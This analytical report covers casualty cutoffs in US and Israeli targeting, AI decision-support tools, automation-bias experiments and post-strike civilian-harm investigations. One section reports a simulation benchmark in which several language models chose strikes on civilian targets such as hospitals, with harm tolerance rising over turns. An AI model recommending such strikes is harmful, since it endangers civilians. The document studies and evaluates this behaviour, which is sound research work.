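Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, described the cutoff's origins to Defense Daily. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving a house in Kandahar. A lawyer at CENTCOM objected that the four people around Omar were civilians. Gersten, who led the Predator operations cell, believed they were bodyguards. The general in charge held fire, and Omar escaped.

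Drone video had let people far from the battlefield join the argument over proportionality. Several months later, CENTCOM held a conference to agree on casualty numbers in advance. Gersten says the conference was meant to settle lawyers' objections so that a commander could act. This is the account of one participant, who thought the lawyer was wrong.

The casualty threshold was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a reported threshold of 35 for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008. During much of the Obama administration, the threshold for most targets was zero, until the military relaxed its rules at the end of 2016. Thresholds also varied with the target. Gersten gives 30 for Osama bin Laden and typically zero for a low-level commander.

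Under a cutoff of zero, strikes that might harm civilians were still allowed if someone more senior approved them. Gersten recalls waking General Lloyd Austin, then the head of CENTCOM, to ask for authority to risk 15 casualties. Austin agreed every time and told Gersten to use his own judgment. If that was typical of urgent strikes, the call informed a senior officer but added little independent scrutiny. Gersten says that when there was time for a discussion, it could take hours.

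According to The Cipher Brief, a partly declassified US review of 2015 to 2017 found that delegating authority to approve strikes was not a major factor in rising civilian casualties in the same campaign. This is consistent with Gersten's account, because delegating approval changes little if more senior commanders rarely refuse strikes.

### Why the Pentagon dropped it

The Pentagon removed the cutoff from its doctrine in 2018 in CJCSI 3160.01C, a later edition of the instruction. Pentagon spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that the military had not found such values "to be either effective or useful".

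Gersten argued that a fixed casualty cutoff cannot account for the confusion and speed of war, and that commanders train for their whole careers to make these decisions. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a cutoff of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Deptula's objection supports a higher cutoff or faster approval more than it supports having no cutoff.

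Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who advises PAX, doubted the estimates themselves. He recalled using old census figures when choosing targets in Iraq in 2003, and said the military did not check its predictions against the number of people killed. Removing the cutoff does not answer this serious objection, because commanders still receive the estimate, and an unreliable estimate can mislead them with or without a limit.

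Supporters saw the cutoff as a way to make commanders confront how much civilian harm is acceptable. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch called it a "forcing mechanism" for that conversation. Chris Woods, director of Airwars, said there was strong evidence that lower cutoffs led to better outcomes for civilians. The article does not include that evidence, and a simple comparison of casualties under different cutoffs would be hard to interpret because the military relaxed its rules while coalition forces were fighting in Mosul, where dense housing would have raised casualties under any cutoff.

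### What is known about practice since 2018

The Joint Targeting School still spends three hours on Level 5 casualty analysis in its 2026 course. Its syllabus mentions a casualty worksheet but no cutoff value. Without a cutoff, the later editions presumably contain some other rule for which strikes go to a higher command, but the syllabus does not describe it. An operation's rules of engagement could also set a numerical limit even if the general instruction does not require one.

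Garlasco said that civilian harm mitigation had replaced the cutoff. He meant a cycle of training, planning, casualty tracking, investigation and learning. The Pentagon has since cut most of its program for that work, about 90 percent according to former personnel cited by ProPublica in March 2026. CENTCOM's team of ten shrank to one, although the command refilled a handful of posts for the war with Iran. CENTCOM's leaders had defended the program in a memo to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's staff, saying it made US forces more precise and more lethal (Defense One, 2026). The Army, under a civilian appointee, supported ending the program entirely.

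Public statements about the Iran campaign do not give a casualty threshold. The New York Times' *Pete Hegseth boasts of ‘maximum’ engagement from US in Iran* (2026) quotes Hegseth promising "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". As more facts emerged about the strike on the school in Minab, Hegseth instead emphasized precautions to protect civilians. "Maximum authorities" suggests that lower-ranking commanders could approve more, but does not show what level of expected harm, if any, still required approval from Washington.

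### The threshold reported for Gaza

An unnamed source in +972 Magazine's 2024 investigation of Lavender gave one account of an Israeli casualty threshold. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) quotes the source as saying that the military could bomb anyone who had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two, killing up to 20 civilians, "even without special permission". The source added that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist". Dorsey also cites a December 2024 New York Times investigation, which reported that Israel had loosened its rules for bombing Hamas fighters.

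If the account is accurate, this threshold worked like the US cutoff, because it determined which strikes needed a superior's permission. It was also much higher than the zero that Gersten describes for low-level commanders, and closer to the value for bin Laden. The US figure includes injuries, while the Israeli source spoke of deaths, so counting both the same way would widen the gap.

The IDF says it assesses the expected harm individually for each target, which contradicts the claim that proportionality did not exist. But its statement could be true even if there was a threshold of 20, because a military can assess every strike individually and still let junior officers approve those with expected casualties below a set number. The orders and approval records would show which account is right.

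Any threshold also depends on the quality of the estimate. If a neighborhood average understates the number of people in a house by a factor of five, as in the earlier invented example, a strike estimated to endanger 20 people could endanger 100.

### Why meeting the cutoff does not make a strike lawful

The cutoff does not account for military advantage. Suppose the cutoff is 5 and two strikes each have a casualty estimate of 3. One would destroy a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a city, and the other would destroy a supply truck that will be on an empty road in an hour. Both are "5 low", but the harm from the second may well be excessive, and the duty to take precautions favors waiting. A strike on the launcher with an estimate of 12 would be "5 high" and could still be lawful.

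Under the 2015 instruction, a projected death toll below the cutoff does not allow a strike without further steps to ensure its legality. Dorsey writes that it may, and some units may have worked that way. The Joint Chiefs of Staff restate the proportionality rule in their introduction to Level 5 and make no exception for a low estimate. They also write that the method should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. The estimate is meant to inform the commander's decision, whether it is low or high.

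Lawyers judge that decision by the "reasonable military commander" standard. As Dorsey explains it, the question is what a trained and competent commander would decide in similar conditions, assessing in good faith the information known at the time. Competent commanders can disagree under this standard, but a decision that none of them would have made fails it, even if the commander who made it was sincere.

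The 2017 Mosul strike shows how much the proportionality judgment depends on the information the approving officer has. Isler wrote that the officer would have assessed proportionality very differently and refused the strike if he had known how many civilians were in the building. Defense Daily reported that bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and that CENTCOM received conflicting information about whether the risk to civilians was high. A reviewer therefore has to ask both what the officer knew and whether he had reason to look further.

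Software raises the same question. A commander who relies on a tool's estimate of 2 casualties may be acting reasonably if the tool has a good record in similar places and nothing contradicts the estimate. That is harder to argue if the staff knows the tool often misses displaced families, or if the video shows a crowd. A tool's error rates are relevant to the legal judgment, and a command that never measures them gives its commanders less basis for relying on its estimates.

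Outsiders rarely have this information soon after a strike. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law is poorly suited to giving the public the immediate legal clarity it wants when an attack kills civilians. A published cutoff would show who should have approved the strike, but it would not provide that clarity.

### Whether numbers displace judgment

More broadly, Dorsey worries that decision-support tools turn a legal and moral judgment into a calculation. The argument draws on work by other legal scholars, including Taylor Woodcock, who studies how machine learning affects human agency in proportionality assessments, and Markus Gunneflo and Gregor Noll, who have written about decision-support technology and the proportionality rule. The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

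1. Proportionality requires a judgment about a particular attack. Commanders have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage in context, and no number fixed in advance can do this for them.
2. The casualty cutoff value put a fixed number where part of that judgment should be, and encouraged people to see civilians as data points.
3. AI tools extend this practice. They automate the estimates and present them quickly, in large numbers and as if they were the best available solution.
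4. Commanders come to depend on the figures. The first estimate they see may act as an anchor that keeps their later judgments close to it, even when new information points elsewhere. Over time they may also lose the skill of making the assessment themselves.
5. Commanders therefore exercise less judgment, and some attacks that an algorithm appears to justify will be unlawful and kill more civilians.

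The treaty supports the first premise, since it provides no common unit for harm and advantage. Gersten's history gives some support to the second. He disliked the cutoff, but he too describes it as an attempt to quantify a moral question, and says its purpose was to let commanders tell lawyers to stand down. His calls to Austin are evidence against the second premise, because once an estimate exceeded the cutoff, the officers went back to judging proportionality for themselves. The cutoff may have discouraged thought mainly about strikes with estimates below it.

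A statistical model can report a range or a probability, and its designers choose whether the commander sees it. So part of the case for the third premise is too strong, namely Dorsey's claim that these systems cannot deal with ambiguity because deterministic data processing leaves no room for uncertainty.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which is a claim about how people behave. Dorsey gives a hypothetical example of anchoring, in which an early casualty figure might influence a commander even after the facts change. This effect is plausible, but measuring it would require giving commanders the same case with different starting estimates and comparing their decisions.

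One reply is that commanders relied on staff estimates long before AI. French doctrine (CICDE, 2014) describes collateral damage estimation as "a decision-support tool, rather than a restrictive framework". The Joint Chiefs of Staff likewise call the estimate one input among many and list others that may outweigh it, including the operation's objectives and the risk to friendly forces. A commander without a number would still have some expectation of the harm, but nobody could check it later. Holewinski's argument for the cutoff applies here too, because a written figure can force a conversation that a hurried staff might otherwise skip.

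This reply works well for a tool that estimates harm, if someone tests its accuracy and the commander can question the result. It works poorly for a tool that labels a strike "proportionate", because that tool would also have to value the military advantage, which depends on the commander's plans and the other ways to achieve them. The commander can ask a staff officer to defend that reasoning, but has little basis for challenging a label.

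A strike record entry that reads "estimate 3, cutoff 5, approved" shows that the right person approved the strike. To show a proportionality judgment, the record would also need to include the advantage the commander expected and why the harm was not excessive in relation to it.

### Testing language models on targeting choices

Language models can now suggest plans as well as supply figures, which raises the question of what harm they would recommend. Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in a simulated air war. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results are most useful as an example of how to run such a test.

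In each simulation, one model played six fictional nations for 14 turns. Each nation could take three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included diplomacy, cyber operations and 15 kinds of military strike. Five of the strikes hit military targets, five hit dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five hit civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Every model went through 30 simulations, ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

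Drinkall counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets. To measure tolerance for harm, Drinkall also assigned each of these targets a casualty value, averaged from three historical attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with at least one civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
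| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value per strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| Average casualty value per strike, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

The casualty values in the last two rows cover only civilian and dual-use strikes. They rose during the simulation for all three models, so a test with only one question per model would not have shown the trend. The choice of model mattered more than the region. However, only the difference between Llama and Gemini in the number of civilian strikes was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

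In each simulation, six nations each take three actions per turn for 14 turns, making 252 choices. Choosing at random from the list would produce about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so even Llama mostly avoided them. A military planner who proposed bombing a hospital once in 30 simulations would still be alarming. Drinkall did not test human planners, and acknowledges that filling half the list with strikes may have encouraged aggression.

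The benchmark tests the principle of distinction more directly than proportionality. It assigns no casualty value to strikes on military targets, so a model that bombed an airbase surrounded by homes would add nothing to its harm score. The value for each dual-use target is also fixed, so a model gets no credit for attacking a railway station at night or with a smaller bomb. Drinkall describes another test, in which Mavi and colleagues gave models unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. Refusing such orders is a useful minimum requirement, but most proportionality decisions involve a lawful target and an uncertain amount of harm.

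A closer test of proportionality would use pairs of cases. In the first pair, testers could keep the expected harm at 8 civilian casualties and change the target from a launcher about to fire to an empty guard post. A model that gave the same advice in both cases would be failing to account for military advantage. In the second pair, testers could keep the target the same and raise the expected casualties from 8 to 80. If the advice still didn't change, the model might be failing to account for civilian harm. Testers could also add a cutoff of 10 casualties to the guard-post case and see whether the model started to recommend the strike simply because 8 is below the cutoff.

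## Human review and automation bias

A bad recommendation from a targeting tool leads to a bad strike only if someone accepts it. Militaries rely on human reviewers to reject bad recommendations, so how well this safeguard works depends on how often reviewers notice them.

### Accepting bad advice and missing what the tool omits

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output, or to miss what it omits, when other evidence should prompt doubt. It leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong recommendation. For example, a tool labels a water tanker as a rocket launcher, and the reviewer approves the target although the video shows a hose. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the tool raised no alert. The map might show no school near the target, so nobody looks closely at the image that shows a playground.

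Errors of omission can be harder to catch because the reviewer has to check every target the tool did not flag. Suppose civilians are present at 100 of 1,000 planned targets, and the tool flags 95 of those 100 with no false alarms. To find the other five, the reviewer has to examine all 905 unflagged targets.

Confirmation bias, which misled the observers in Kabul, can occur without software. It can also lead people to dismiss a correct software warning because it contradicts their first belief. If that belief came from a tool's label, confirmation bias can combine with automation bias.

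Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's good advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's AEGIS combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. Algorithm aversion can kill civilians if operators reject a tool's correct warning about them, whereas rejecting a target that a tool proposes may only mean that the force loses a chance to strike it.

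### How the catch rate affects the result

The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers stop. Suppose 5 percent of a tool's recommendations are wrong, which is 50 in every 1,000. A reviewer who catches 80 percent of them stops 40 and approves 10, so 1 percent of the original recommendations are both wrong and approved. A reviewer who catches 30 percent stops 15 and approves 35, or 3.5 percent. In general:

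wrong approvals = recommendations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

| Invented case | Recommendations | Error rate | Catch rate | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,000 | 5% | 80% | 10 |
| Weak review | 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 35 |
| Better tool, weak review | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 14 |
| Careful review, ten times the volume | 10,000 | 5% | 80% | 100 |

In the third case, the tool makes fewer than half as many mistakes as in the first, but more mistakes get through because the reviewer has relaxed. This could happen in practice. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

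More recommendations lead to more wrong approvals even when the quality of review stays the same. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, contrasts a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If reviewers wrongly approved 1 percent of the recommendations in each, the first would produce one wrong approval a year and the second about 180.

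An evaluation that reports a reviewer's catch rate should also report the share of correct recommendations the reviewer rejects, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is no use to the commander.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They had invited 529 students from a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same experiment in 2022. All 702 were aged 25 or under and had some university education.

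Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer. The last five were harder, with some features less visible or completely hidden.

After each first answer, participants received advice from a supposed teammate, except in a control condition, where the first answer stood. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomly made the advice right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer.

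The researchers measured errors in the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check that advice against the picture. Cadets followed the AI's advice and switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of these rounds (20 of 516), compared with 9.0 percent for the public (143 of 1,592), a statistically significant difference.

Those percentages appear to include the rounds in which the AI was right, which would be about half of all rounds. A separate analysis of wrong advice alone is more useful for estimating how often people catch the AI's errors. That analysis adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI, and predicted that cadets would follow wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3).

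Reading these results as catch rates of about 92 and 82 percent would overstate how often participants caught the AI's mistakes. The researchers' definition of automation bias did not count cases where a participant's first answer was wrong and the AI agreed with it. In those cases the participant had no reason to switch, so the mistake remained.

The study found no significant difference in algorithm aversion between cadets (44.4 percent) and the public (45.1 percent). The researchers conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. This conclusion is doubtful because the 516 cadet rounds are close to the number in which cadets would have received any AI advice, including advice that matched their first answer. If those rounds were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept that answer would count as having rejected correct advice.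 The researchers acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the algorithm.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the advice came from a source described as extensively tested. Whether the source was an AI or a human made little difference. The researchers see this as well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random whichever way the testing was described. The cadets were responding to claims about testing, so a false or outdated claim could mislead them.

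It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI, and West Point teaches them to work with it, but they were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got 52 percent, close to chance. The analysis adjusts for practice scores and still finds a difference, but it cannot separate the effect of training from the effects of selection or the three years between the surveys. The experiment also tested only errors of commission.

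### Experiments with civilians

The comparison group came from a larger study of 9,000 adults. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) found that reliance on AI advice rose and then fell with knowledge of AI. People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those with a modest background and 16 percent for those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people more willing to defer. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on the AI more than error.

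*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found far more deference. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images, each shown for 650 milliseconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, which participants had to recall. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

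When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people, and 67 percent of the time in an online experiment with 423. Accuracy fell from 72 to 54 percent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 percent in the second.

Holbrook's participants had some reason to defer. They were unsure of their own memory, received no feedback, and in the second experiment rated the robot as more capable than themselves. They also could not look at the marked image again, whereas participants in the easier aircraft rounds could check the features. The studies measure deference differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but the difference in what participants could check probably explains part of the gap. A reviewer who sees a suspicion score without the underlying intelligence is closer to the position of Holbrook's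 participants.

### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

In the largest military study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real targeting tool and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when expected collateral damage was high (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*). Shereshevsky says participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the tool. More detailed information eliminated the gap, and the researchers found no automation bias.

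This is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to software, but weaker evidence that they catch its mistakes, because someone can approve fewer AI-proposed strikes without being any better at telling good proposals from bad ones. If the added detail makes people more willing to approve a recommendation, it helps when the recommendation is right but does harm when a wrong one comes with a convincing explanation.

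An Australian study, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested how correct and wrong AI labels affect decisions to shoot. Cadets had to protect colleagues with a remote-controlled gun. In each of 12 video clips, someone approached and produced a weapon or a harmless object such as a camera. The clips carried correct AI labels, wrong labels or none. The labels had no significant effect on decisions to shoot in the first round, with 54 cadets, or in a second round, with 27 cadets and blurred footage.

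The samples were too small to rule out an important effect. In one set of blurred clips, the model's estimate was 87 percent correct decisions with wrong labels and 70 percent with no labels, and even that difference was not significant. The cadets also made serious mistakes that correct labels did not noticeably prevent. When a person in military clothing had a wrong label, cadets decided correctly an estimated 94 percent of the time if the person held a rifle but only 32 percent if the person held a camera. The researchers think the camera's unusual shape was partly to blame.

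Advice can also change judgments that have no correct answer. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked with a robot or human adviser for three months, then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians. After advice to minimize total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their choice. Of those 30, 28 changed again when the adviser recommended protecting civilians. The study had no group that reconsidered without advice, so it cannot show how much the advice itself mattered. But the nearly identical results for robots and humans suggest that a commander could be as open to influence from a staff officer as from a machine.

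### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a combination of machine and human failures. The automated systems for tracking aircraft and distinguishing friend from foe made errors, and the Army's established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

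Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a Defense Science Board task force's figures for the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, when Patriot batteries might have been expected to counter nine ballistic missile attacks while aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With so few real threats among so many flights, even a very low rate of false alarms could produce more false threats than real ones. Britain's defense ministry found that the battery that hit a British Tornado jet also lacked its communications equipment, which was still in transit.

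John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with 35 years of Patriot experience, analyzed the incidents for the Washington think tank CNAS (2017). He concluded that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system" (quoted in Breaking Defense). The F-18 shootdown happened after the Army had introduced safety measures to put people firmly in control, so adding a human decision was not enough to prevent it.

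An air-defense crew may have only seconds before a missile arrives, and waiting can lead to deaths on its own side. Staff planning a strike can usually wait, ask for more intelligence or cancel. But their evidence is often harder to interpret, because an aircraft's speed and course can be measured, while a judgment about how a building is used may rest on an old report. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) also distinguishes modern machine learning from earlier, "more bounded" autonomous systems. The Patriot incidents are strong evidence that a human operator can fail to stop an automated error, but because of these differences they do not show how often a targeting staff would fail to stop one.

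### Twenty seconds per name

Some of the Israeli officers who spoke to +972 Magazine in 2024 said they spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. One said this was mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify terrorist operatives and said that analysts must independently verify every target.

Kahn and colleagues write that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were "likely incorrect", citing a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. Even if they are right, the length of the review still matters, because more of the names that reach a reviewer will be wrong if commanders accept less certain identifications.

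The legal expert Mimran, who has taken part in deliberations over targets located by such a system, told SIGNAL Media that a team of experts weighs the intelligence, the risks, the military benefit and the law. That account concerns the Gospel, so it does not contradict what the officers said about Lavender. A 20-second check could also follow a longer review by someone else, in which case the records of that review would matter most.

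A reviewer can read a summary screen in 20 seconds and may notice that the name belongs to a woman, that a required field is blank or that the last sighting is months old. That is too little time to listen to the intercepted calls behind a score, find out whether a phone has changed hands, study who lives in the house or ask another analyst. The reviewer would probably approve a person wrongly listed as a target if the file was complete and consistent.

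The number of names to review explains the pressure to be quick. Lavender reportedly marked 37,000 people. At 20 seconds per name, one person would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, to review them all. At 30 minutes per name, the review would take more than 2,300 shifts.

Responsible Statecraft argues that people cannot verify enough targets to support 1,000 strikes a day, but that depends on staffing. In an eight-hour shift, 63 people could complete 1,000 half-hour reviews. A cell of about 20, like the one in the Army's Maven exercises, would have less than 10 minutes of one person's time for each target, even if its members did nothing else.

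### What changes the catch rate

Reviewers make fewer checks when they have less time. Horowitz and Kahn found that people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and hid more of the aircraft. The increase therefore cannot be attributed to time pressure alone.

The aircraft and robot experiments made people commit to an answer before they saw any advice. When a targeting tool opens with a box around a suspected launcher, the reviewer sees the advice before forming a judgment. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring a period of deliberation before the recommendation appears, or showing it only on request. Presentation style also matters, though less. Their participants reversed their answers in 65 percent of disagreements with a plain machine and 68 percent with a humanlike robot. Hood (2023) found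 that experienced professionals were more accurate with AI whose recommendations were easier to explain, although they engaged reluctantly with sophisticated algorithms.

Reviewers' stated confidence is a poor substitute for testing them. In a study of civilians solving puzzles, accuracy fell to about 31 percent when a chatbot gave wrong advice, yet access to the chatbot raised people's confidence (PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*).

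Reviewers need to know the task well enough to challenge the tool's output. A general course on AI will not teach them task-specific skills such as recognizing a rocket launcher. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS to show how an organization's training, processes and policies influence automation bias.

None of these experiments varied the rank of the person giving or reviewing the advice. A junior analyst who must justify every rejection to a colonel, but can approve without explanation, has an obvious reason to approve. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing procedures call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with decisions by senior leaders rather than the operator's psychology. They suggest testing this with teams.

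Even a perfect reviewer can catch only the errors that the evidence on the screen reveals. Suppose 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations in the earlier example come from outdated database entries, and the reviewer has nothing else to check those entries against. The reviewer can then catch at most 20 of the 50, or 40 percent, so at least 3 percent of all recommendations are wrong and still approved. A second reviewer with the same screen would not raise this limit.

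### From the experiments to a targeting cell

The experiments support only the limited conclusion that some people on real targeting staffs may follow wrong advice even when they could check it, and that military personnel do not always defer to a machine. A command therefore has no good reason to assume either that its reviewers will approve whatever the tool recommends or that they will catch most errors. How many they catch probably depends heavily on whether they can see independent evidence and have time to use it.

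The experiments cannot establish how often reviewers would catch a targeting tool's errors. In the aircraft experiments, about half of the advice was wrong, whereas a reviewer of a good tool might see hundreds of correct recommendations before a bad one. Given Lyell and Coiera's findings, the real catch rate could be lower. The participants also worked alone for a short time, while specialists in a targeting cell can challenge one another but may also work long shifts for weeks. The Israeli study used the most realistic tool, but its main result concerns willingness to approve strikes, not success in finding errors.

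The evidence is weakest on errors of omission. The West Point experiment could not measure them, and no participant in the other experiments had to find a school missing from a map or a family missing from a casualty estimate. To learn how often its reviewers would notice such omissions, a command has to give them test cases where it already knows the answer, including some in which the tool raises no alert.

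## Assessing and investigating harm after a strike

A test case has a known answer, but after a real strike someone has to find out whether the staff's estimate was right. US forces have two processes for this. Combat assessment, the last phase of the targeting cycle, mainly covers whether the attack worked. A civilian-harm review usually begins only when someone reports that civilians were hurt.

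### From impact to investigation

If a bomb destroys a warehouse and brings down part of the house next door, the battle damage assessment covers the physical damage to the warehouse and whether the enemy can still use it. The collateral damage assessment covers the house. Analysts usually base both on aircraft video and later imagery, which may show the damage to the house but not who was inside.

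If a relative, soldier, journalist or monitoring group then reports casualties, staff check whether a US strike could have caused them. A commander who accepts the report may also order a formal investigation.

| Stage | Question | What staff normally record | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle damage assessment | Did the attack have the intended effect? | Damage to the target and loss of its function | Who was inside |
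| Collateral damage assessment | What else did the weapon damage? | Damaged buildings and visible casualties | People under rubble, and those who died later |
| Initial review | Could a US strike have caused the reported harm? | Place, time and any matching strike | Details that the person reporting could add if asked |
| Credibility decision | Did the strike probably harm civilians? | Accepted or rejected, with a casualty figure | A visit to the site and interviews with survivors |
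| Formal investigation | What happened, why, and who was responsible? | Statements, technical evidence and findings | What the software and databases showed at the time of the decision |

In its civilian-casualty report for 2024, the Department of Defense counted a case only if the available information made it "more likely than not" that at least one civilian casualty had occurred. This test is reasonable for a single case but can distort a total. If ten reports each describe one death and each has a 40 percent chance of being true, the expected number of deaths is four, but the official count is zero. If each has a 60 percent chance, the expected number is six, but the count is ten. Weak evidence therefore tends to lower the total, and evidence is weakest where nobody visits the site.

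A rejected report may still be true. In its monthly reports on Iraq and Syria, the US-led coalition against Islamic State classed reports as "non-credible" for several reasons, including that it had recorded no strike in the area or that the report did not give enough detail about the time and place. If a strike log has the wrong coordinates, a true report may not match any strike in it.

Formal investigations can recover much more. The Mosul inquiry tested explosive residue, and the Kunduz inquiry traced how warnings moved through the chain of command. Both followed strikes that had killed dozens of people and drawn international attention, so they do not show how carefully the military examines a report of one or two deaths.

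The current policy on these reviews, DoD Instruction 3000.17, covers military operations that can harm civilians, except detention operations (Department of Defense, 2023). It requires interviews with witnesses and survivors only "to the extent reasonably practical". Daphne Eviatar of Amnesty International USA objects in InterAction's *Defense Department Releases First-Ever Policy on Civilian Harm Mitigation* that a fair assessment depends on such interviews. Some flexibility is unavoidable because investigators often cannot enter enemy-held territory. They can still telephone people there, so a file without interviews should at least record why nobody attempted them.

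### Rules that outlasted their staff

The written rules appear to remain in force. In August 2026, the Joint Targeting School's *Combat Assessment (CA) Course* (2026) was still teaching the method in the CJCSI 3162 series. CJCSI 5840.01, the Joint Staff's instruction on civilian harm, dates from July 2024, and the DoD Inspector General (2026) listed it among the department's policies in May 2026.

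Instruction 3000.17 is less certain to remain in force. The secretary of the Army proposed eliminating it in February 2025, and Defense Secretary Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026. In June the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, still cited the instruction in a new directive. Federal law requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy and to follow it.

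The offices that carry out the Pentagon's policy on civilian harm have shrunk faster than the policy has. The DoD Inspector General found that by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed 7 of the 11 objectives in its 2022 action plan on civilian harm. Progress then stalled, and the Pentagon had fully completed none of them by the September 2025 deadline. The steering committee stopped meeting, and the Army stopped funding a shared database of civilian-harm incidents due to go into use on 1 October 2025. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might no longer be complying with its own policy. The under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed a plan to ensure compliance, and the Joint Staff maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties.

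The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to 9 during 2025. After the United States attacked Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to submit evidence of civilian casualties to US Southern Command and learned that the command had no way to receive it. The Pentagon redirected the group to the center. Defense One reported in August 2026 that the backlash might lead to a partial restoration of the program.

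### What the broad reviews found

*Department of Defense Issues Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* recounts several demands Congress made about civilian harm, including one for an independent assessment of the Pentagon's civilian-casualty procedures. The research organization RAND published that assessment in January 2022. RAND found considerable weaknesses in how the military assessed and investigated civilian harm, and differences in practice between theaters. Because RAND studied procedures, its work is more useful for explaining why harm goes unrecorded than for estimating how much goes unrecorded.

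The 2021 New York Times investigation examined 1,311 of the military's own assessments of reported civilian casualties, mostly from the air war against Islamic State. The military had accepted 216 of the reports as credible, or about one in six. Military investigators had visited the site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two.

The low acceptance rate doesn't prove that the other 1,095 reports were true. Several air forces were bombing the same areas, so some reports must have concerned another force's strike. But with so few visits and interviews, the military had little way to tell a false report from a true report of harm that its cameras had missed.

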